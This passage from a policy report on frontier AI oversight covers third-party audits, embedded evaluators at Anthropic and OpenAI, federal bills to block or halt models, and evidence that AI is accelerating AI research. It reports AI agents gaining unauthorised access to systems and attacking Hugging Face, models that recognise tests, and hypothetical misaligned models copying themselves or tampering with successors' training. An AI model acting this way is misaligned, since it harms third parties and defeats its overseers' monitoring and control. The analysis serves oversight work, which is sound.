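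Six countries and ten companies made a similar promise in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories will accept outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. "Where appropriate" lets a company decline a test it dislikes, so the Paris Call is probably weaker than the White House accord. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both. Google and Meta signed only the White House accord, and Microsoft signed only the Paris Call.

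### How an audit works

Brundage and colleagues described what such an audit should involve eight months before the accord. They define frontier AI auditing as a process in which a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously checks a developer's claims about safety and security, and compares the developer's practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Some of the paper's 48 authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which now do such assessments, so they have both experience with the idea and a stake in it.

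The audit examines the company as a whole, because a model can cause harm inside the company even if it is never released. It covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. Depending on the scope, auditors may need to see inside the model, interview staff, and study the training process, the allocation of computing power and the records of safety decisions. A few members of the team can examine the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

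Auditors should choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's. The company may correct factual errors but should not influence the conclusions. The company's board and executives get the full report, regulators sometimes do, and the public gets a summary or a redacted version. Auditors should state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion should lapse when those conditions no longer hold. A finding about a model's safeguards may be out of date within days if the company retrains the model.

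Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much confidence an audit justifies. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and auditors at that level rely heavily on what the company tells them. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of the company's risks. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

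Suppose a company states that it monitors all internal use of its newest model. At a low level of assurance, the auditor might read a description of the monitoring system and the company's own test results. At a higher level, the auditor would compare the monitoring records with the records of computer use and plant a few suspicious conversations to see whether anyone reacts. At the top level, the auditor would have to establish that the company is not also running the model on hidden computers, which is much harder.

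### What a visitor misses

Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Testing at the end may also be too late for some of the worst risks, because a misaligned model already in use inside the company might set up unauthorised copies of itself or tamper with the training of its successor.

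An embedded evaluator with employee-like access can follow a model through training and watch how the company handles warnings. Watching the company matters because much of the risk depends on its procedures. Testing a model would not show whether the monitors cover every place it runs, or whether anyone reads the alerts. Embedding also helps with models that can recognise a test, because the evaluator can study records of ordinary work, where the model is less likely to behave well just because it detects a test.

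Preparing for outside scrutiny can uncover problems before the evaluators have looked at anything. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff discovered that the search had missed some. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

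Outside testers also bring risks. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. AISI has reported unsanctioned behaviour during its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. Each additional organisation that runs a model without its usual safeguards is another place it might escape from, so auditors need good containment as much as developers do.

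### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the best-documented example of outside checking so far. In the 186-page report, Anthropic assesses the danger from its own models. It raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

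Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight claims. It first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they probably could not do much harm unnoticed. It then argues that known misalignment is unlikely to cause much harm, and that undiscovered, severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. If a model does turn out to be misaligned, Anthropic expects its monitoring and other safeguards to prevent most of the harm. The remaining claims cover misalignment that appears only in certain situations, deliberate sabotage of a model's aims, and whether Anthropic has considered the right threats.

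Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's verdict on 20 October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of July was low. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk.

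Some invented numbers show why the reason for agreeing matters. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model capable of causing one covertly (a 2% chance), misalignment severe enough to make it try (10%), and safeguards that fail to stop it (20%). If these are independent, the overall chance is 0.04%. If progress raises the first figure to 50% and nothing else changes, the overall chance rises 25-fold, to 1%. Someone who thought the evidence on alignment and safeguards was too weak to put either of the other two figures below 50% would start at 0.5% and end at 12.5%.

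So the verdict was reassuring about July but provides little evidence about the following year. The review was also slow, coming out more than nine weeks after Anthropic published its report in mid-August. The delay matters more because the conclusion rests on limited capability, the part of the argument that changes fastest, rather than on safeguards that stay in place.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. That version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and after seeing them METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither, though METR made minor changes in response to its comments.

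METR had reached a similar verdict on a different question in the spring. Reviewing Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research and development was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The error was fairly minor, but nobody outside the company could have found it without the underlying answers. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion largely because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

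### Six evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic has since given METR much more access. On 15 October 2026, it announced employee-like access for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators*. The company said that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, and that it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as its own staff do. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also working as evaluators, and Anthropic has held early discussions with Hugging Face.

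Six METR employees now have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

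The right to redact soon proved important. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research, discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a respectable safety reason as well as a commercial one. But METR adds that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts would want to see it.

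METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and indicate which findings depended on them. It also disagreed with Anthropic publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

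OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access chief executive Sam Altman had pledged in September. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that tough tests do not bring out such behaviour, that it has not happened in internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

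| Assessment | What the assessors can use | What the company can keep from the public |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of misalignment at Anthropic | The internal risk report only | Anything, by veto or redaction, though Anthropic used neither |
| METR's November assessment of research speed at Anthropic | Extensive non-public data | Any non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |
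| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and conversations with researchers | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |

In the two METR assessments, greater access came with heavier redaction, as might be expected when an evaluator sees more that the company wants to protect. The public therefore increasingly has to trust the evaluator's judgement instead of checking the evidence, which makes the evaluator's independence more important.

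### How independent can they be?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom financial regulators place inside large banks. The comparison works well for access, because both sit among the employees, see confidential records and can notice problems before they appear in an annual report.

Outside auditors in AI companies have less power than bank supervisors. A bank supervisor has public authority to demand documents and order the bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot remove the supervisor. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI company staff, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of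 those staff. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

Gyges goes further, suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. METR's record counts against that, because METR has been more critical than a captive auditor would have been. It criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and again in October, and it expected Anthropic to revise the February report after the first review. But METR can only persuade, and nothing in its agreement would stop Anthropic from releasing a model that METR thought dangerous.

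The accord has the same weakness, because each company picks its own auditor. A company that dislikes one firm's standards can hire another, which gives a firm that needs the work a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and standard contract terms to prevent companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. One of their more ambitious proposals is a body, modelled on the organisation that oversees company auditors in the United States, that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

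Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, is doing work that may be very useful to OpenAI but is hard to call an independent audit. It studies how models work internally, and its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down.

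Qualified people are also scarce. If each of the six signatories needed a team the size of METR's at Anthropic, that would take 36 specialists, as many as the EU has in its entire model evaluation unit. METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study it ran in early 2026 of AI agents used inside four companies. A handful of organisations cannot examine every leading developer continuously, and companies rushing to hire somebody by 31 December may settle for a firm that knows auditing but not AI. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the exercise "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

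### Whether staff can speak freely

Employees often know which alerts people ignore and which tests went badly, so evaluators depend on talking to them. A dispute at OpenAI may have made such conversations harder. On 9 October the company announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, an investigation found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company insists that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

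The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. A developer needs confidentiality rules that bind its safety staff, because details of an unreleased model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But if Korbak's job included talking to METR, OpenAI should have made the limits of those conversations clear. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage other employees from speaking, since people will probably tell evaluators less if they don't know which remarks could get them fired.

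The limits in OpenAI's November agreements protect the company more obviously than its employees. Apollo Research cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule guards against publishing rumours, but it also lets OpenAI withhold an accurate account that only one employee can give. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

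The law may not help such an employee much either. SB 53 protects certain staff from retaliation when they take a warning to specified recipients, but these do not seem to include private evaluators such as METR. Adding evaluators to the list would burden developers very little, provided that the evaluators still had to keep technical secrets.

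## Government power to block a release: the federal bills of 2026

Under the White House accord, an auditor who thinks a model is dangerous can say so but cannot block its release. Several bills in Congress would give the federal government that power over the few companies that build the most capable models. None had become law by early December 2026.

### Testing without a law

CAISI tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. In August 2024, its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the White House's attitude after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Officials had spent months dismissing national security worries about AI and had mostly tried to override state safety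 laws. An executive order now provides for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to a Roll Call article republished by ArcaMax, and in August the White House added a voluntary testing framework. A company would not break any law by skipping a voluntary test or releasing a model after a bad result.

Refusing may be harder in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, think that legally requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The federal government also has other ways to put pressure on developers. After releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic had to suspend them temporarily under an export-control directive.

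The United States therefore has some of the power of a licensing system without a licensing law. No statute specifies how safe a model must be or how long a review may take. Even a company hostile to regulation might accept this as an argument for legislation, because informal pressure is hard to predict or challenge in court.

### Three bills compared

Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy released the draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Democratic senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to Targeted News Service. The third bill is a revision of the FRONTIER Act, which Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

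All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table follows Hashim and colleagues' comparison.

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
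| What a model must meet | Safety standards set by the government | The regulator's conditions for a licence | No binding federal safety standards |
| Approval before release | No general licence, but the Commerce Secretary can block a release | Required | No general licence, but the government can block a dangerous model |

An independent verification organisation is a private body that checks developers under government supervision. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of Fathom, which promotes this approach, argues in a statement on the July bill (carried by Capitol Releases) that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. He wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that such a market would have to start from scratch, and that with only about five frontier laboratories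 to examine, the government might do the job faster and more independently. That seems right for now, since each of the five laboratories would have a lot of influence over verifiers who depended on so few customers.

FRONTIER sets no binding standards, which makes the bill more flexible but also makes it harder to predict which models the government would block. Without a published standard to design for, a developer can do little to prepare for an official's judgement that the finished model is too dangerous.

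SAFE would require tests before internal deployment as well as before release. MONITOR's licence applies only to release, so a company could presumably use an unlicensed model on its own code and computers for months. Like other release rules, the licence requirement would not have covered the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. SAFE might not have covered that model either, because the agents were taking a test at the time, and SAFE would apply only if a test counted as internal deployment. SAFE's evaluators, like those in AB 1, might have noticed the problem earlier.

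SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If the final wording makes this liability strict, a company in Hugging Face's position could seek compensation without proving that OpenAI had been careless. Liability takes effect only after harm, but unlike testing, it doesn't depend on a government expert spotting the danger in advance. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks liability for severe harms is what would give a developer's other duties real consequences.

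### Stopping a model that is already running

SAFE would give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). A halting order could apply to a model that passed its tests and then turned out to be dangerous.

A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, addresses whether a developer could obey such an order. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain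 emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

Requiring a company to be able to turn off its own software is useful because the company may not have track of every version. When OpenAI shut down its research model in July, it missed a related version, which it found four days later. A large developer may run many copies and variants of a model for different teams, and it can fully carry out an order to stop "the model" only if it has a complete list of them.

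The government can block an open-weight model only before its release, because no order can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### Eighteen months is a long time

Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues think SAFE is the strongest of the three bills and call this delay its biggest problem.

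Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released Claude Opus 4.8 in May and Fable 5 on 9 June. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same nine weeks. A company that released one major model every nine weeks would release eight before SAFE's standards applied. Eighteen months before the draft appeared, Claude Opus 4 had just come out, and Anthropic was worried about whether it could help a novice plan a biological weapon. By the time of the draft, federal lawmakers were also dealing with agents that had broken into another company.

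If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, it would grow roughly 14-fold in 18 months. At AISI's earlier estimate of eight months per doubling, it would still grow almost fivefold. If open-weight models stay less than a year behind closed ones, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as today's best closed models before the standards take effect.

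The actual wait would be longer because Congress must first pass the bill. A new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. If SAFE became law on 1 July 2027, most of it would apply from 1 January 2029.

The emergency power would help in the meantime only if the Secretary knew when to use it. Government evaluators would provide that knowledge, but government evaluation is probably one of the measures that have to wait. Until it began, the Secretary would depend on voluntary tests, state incident reports and what companies chose to announce. If the power had existed in July 2026, the government would probably have learned of the need to use it from OpenAI's announcement on the 21st, after Hugging Face had already removed the agents.

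Some delay is reasonable because a regulator has to hire people, consult the industry and write standards that can survive a lawsuit. The EU allowed two years. SB 53 took effect after only three months, but it mostly required documents that the big companies already had.

Congress could split the bill the same way. Developers already let CAISI test some models and have systems for handling incidents, so requirements to give testers access and report incidents could take effect within two or three months. The technical standards could come later. The July version of FRONTIER set 180-day deadlines for writing rules, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). An agency can miss such a deadline, but it would have to explain why.

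### What a licence adds

OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS, before licensing lost political support. A licence requires the developer to show that a model is safe enough, whereas a halting order requires the government to show that the model is dangerous.

How much this matters depends on whether a release can be undone. If OpenAI puts a dangerous closed model on its website, it can withdraw the model within hours, so a fast halting order could prevent much of the harm that a licence would. Some harm could happen in those hours, and somebody has to notice the danger. But with a halting order, the public gets the model sooner, and the government needs to intervene only in the rare bad case. An open-weight release can't be undone, so the case for a licence is much stronger for open-weight models at the frontier than for closed ones, although Narayanan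 and Kapoor would see this as the slippery slope they warned about. Foreign developers are a further difficulty, because Americans can download Chinese open-weight models from servers that US officials don't control.

The first drawback of a licence is delay. Holding back a model that finds software flaws, as with Mythos Preview, leaves some defenders weaker, so a slow licence can reduce safety as well as convenience.

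A licence could also protect the companies that already have one. A large laboratory can pay staff to prepare applications, and they will soon know the reviewers. To spare smaller firms, the July FRONTIER bill would limit its main duties to companies that spend heavily on AI research and development. According to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, this would let smaller innovators build new technology "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape". The worry about protecting incumbents is weaker for the most expensive models, where a single training run costs over $100 million, but stronger for open-weight developers of any size, since a cautious regulator may never want to approve a release that can't be undone.

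Political misuse is harder to guard against. The president can fire the Commerce Secretary, and so could have a licence withheld to punish a company that had criticised the administration, or demand changes to how a chatbot discusses politics in return for approval. Halting orders carry the same risk, but licensing gives officials more opportunities for misuse, because every model needs a licence and an official can block one by doing nothing. Jacobs's office promises due process. To offer much protection, that would have to include written reasons, grounds limited to catastrophic harm and a quick appeal to a judge.

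### Who would do the reviews?

The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a federal testing requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

Suppose five companies each submit a model every nine weeks, about 29 a year in all, and each review takes six specialists six weeks. Two teams of six can finish about 17 reviews a year. After a year, 12 models would be waiting, and the next company to apply would wait about eight months for its review to begin. Four teams could finish about 35 reviews a year, so queues would be short. In this invented example, adding 12 specialists would keep the system workable and prevent delays from becoming an accidental ban.

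Twelve people is a small number for the federal government, but specialists in AI and virology or hacking are scarce, and the companies under review can pay them far more. If every review needed separate experts in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, the total would rise quickly. MONITOR would rely on private organisations for the testing. Those organisations would share the hiring problem, but someone in government must still understand the results well enough to decide.

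### Ways to keep reviews short

Other regulators have dealt with this problem. In US merger control, companies planning a large deal must notify the government and then wait, usually for 30 days. They can then complete the deal unless the government asks for more information or goes to court. For many medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration has a shorter route if a new product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

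Default approval would prevent the accidental ban in the example above. But if every review had to end within six weeks of submission, two teams would still complete only 17, and the other 12 models would be released unexamined. A company might even time a release for a busy month to avoid review. Letting the regulator extend the deadline once, for stated reasons, would give some protection against this.

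Quick clearance looks more promising. Suppose half of the 29 submissions are minor updates or weaker models that a team can clear in a week. The full reviews then take about 87 team-weeks a year and the quick ones about 14, or 101 in total. Two teams have 104 team-weeks, which is barely enough. Without the quick route, the same submissions would need 173. A "minor" update could turn out to matter, so a quick check would still have to include a few tests for dangerous skills.

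Neither Jacobs's announcement nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three bills mentions a review deadline, approval by default or a faster route for weaker models. The bills mostly limit delay in other ways. The July version of FRONTIER covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations and had higher tiers for the developers that spent the most, so most AI products would not have needed review. SAFE and FRONTIER also avoid a general licence, so developers can release a model unless an official steps in. MONITOR most needs a deadline and a faster route, because developers cannot release a model until someone approves it.

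### How dangerous is dangerous enough?

Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), federal officials could stop a company from releasing or using a model only when there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that it would cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

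Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of this kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

The numbers come from laws like SB 53, which use them to define the risks a company must plan for. Using them to define when the government may step in is much more restrictive, mainly because the risk must be "imminent". Anthropic restricted Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a danger, not because it thought an attack was imminent. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government would need far stronger evidence to block a competitor's release than Anthropic needed to restrict its own.

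Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. That could happen if courts read the narrow test as replacing the government's broader powers, such as export controls. Anthropic's spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June.

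A narrow trigger leaves little room for political misuse and would hardly ever delay a harmless product, but it seems too narrow for biological weapons. An attack could come months after a release, and nobody may see the attacker's preparations. A better test would be whether a model could substantially help cause harm on this scale and whether its safeguards were adequate. That test would still exempt nearly every model, and it would let the government act without waiting for a plot.

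### Should federal law replace state law?

Trahan and Obernolte began with a much longer bill, a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act released in June. It would have made the leading state requirements national. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents to federal and state regulators, and submit to outside audits, or face civil penalties.

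In some ways the draft was stricter than SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a catastrophic risk did not have to come from a single incident, and that a company might have to report a safety incident even if nobody had been hurt. The Hugging Face attack might have been reportable under that wording, though it was not in California. But the draft left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer, and it exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less.

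In exchange, it would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists training requirements and standards for evaluating models among the rules that states would lose. States could still regulate what happens after deployment and enforce generally applicable laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*.

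Supporters of overriding state laws want one set of rules instead of fifty, though the three existing state laws on frontier AI differ little. Opponents come from both parties. Republican Chip Roy called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, complained that the draft did too little to justify displacing state laws. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because its override was so broad.

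*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* recounts that Trahan and Obernolte introduced the first FRONTIER Act seven weeks later, with a narrower override of state law than they had originally planned. The revised version, like SAFE and MONITOR, leaves stronger state laws in place.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

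Overriding state law would be especially risky in a bill with SAFE's timetable. If state laws lapsed on the day the president signed and federal standards arrived 18 months later, developers would face fewer binding rules in the meantime than they do now. Any deal to override state law should therefore end each state duty only when an equivalent federal one takes effect, roughly as SB 53 already allows for incident reports.

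The Great American AI Act draft still has supporters, and Newsweek notes that it could conflict with some testing requirements in California's new bills. If Congress passed the draft as written, California could probably continue its lawsuit against OpenAI, because the suit relies on laws of general applicability. But the state probably could not send its own evaluators into the company under AB 1 until the three years were over.

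## Limiting the speed of progress: the pacing proposals

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities grow, without stopping development. A licence or a halting order, by contrast, deals with one model at a time. During 2026 many of the people who build frontier models began to ask for pacing. In September Amodei gave two reasons for joining them. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face and the prospect of a much worse one.

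The speed of AI progress matters because safeguards take time to build and check. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report, for example, took more than nine weeks to appear. If capabilities grow twice as fast, as much progress happens during a nine-week review as used to happen in eighteen weeks.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best outside evidence is METR's November assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They relied heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025,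 with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

The figure depends heavily on the analysis. Other methods gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Outsiders would have had trouble seeing the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, an interpretation that the unreleased models rule out.

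METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. But progress can speed up for other reasons. In April 2024, when AI was doing little of the research, the best score on Epoch AI's index began rising almost twice as fast, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% estimate, so readers cannot check them.

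OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents failed 75% of the time at complex coding for the software that runs models.

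These success rates don't directly measure how much agents speed up research. Suppose tasks of this kind fill half of a researcher's week and agents complete 46% of them without supervision. The researcher saves 23% of the week and works about 1.3 times as fast. Even if the whole job consisted of such tasks, the gain would be less than twofold. The real effect could be larger, because agents also help with tasks they cannot finish alone, or smaller, because somebody has to check their work. An earlier OpenAI figure is even easier to misread. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the 3.1 measures how long agents run, which can be a full day even when they discover nothing.

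Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if automation is a plausible cause. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said this was "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The statement therefore adds little independent evidence that progress has already doubled.

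The company had been close to the threshold of a twofold speedup for months. In its August report, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a rule that depends on the difference leaves the decision to whoever writes the report.

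### How faster research could compound

Cotra uses METR's estimate to infer how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Capabilities grow through more training compute and better algorithms. If the two have contributed equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If algorithms contribute two-thirds of the total, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

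Finding better algorithms requires both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, progress rises with the square root of labour, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises her guess to about ten times, because the easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

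A tenfold gain is hard to reconcile with agents that complete 46% of short tasks. Anthropic may be well ahead of OpenAI, most of the benefit may come from people and agents working together, or METR's factor of two may be too high. The staff estimates are not enough to resolve this. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey in May, it noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

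Recursive self-improvement becomes explosive only if research speeds up faster than it gets harder. Suppose one round of improvement takes a year and doubles the speed of research. If later rounds are no harder, the next takes six months, the one after takes three, and all the rest finish within two years of the start. If each round is also twice as hard as the last, every round takes a year and progress does not become explosive. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which is why Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within that time. The extrapolation is naive because the difficulty could rise at any point. But METR had also warned in May that a large acceleration could be dangerous well before AI does all the research, so the case for pacing does not depend on self-improvement becoming explosive.

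### From a letter to draft laws

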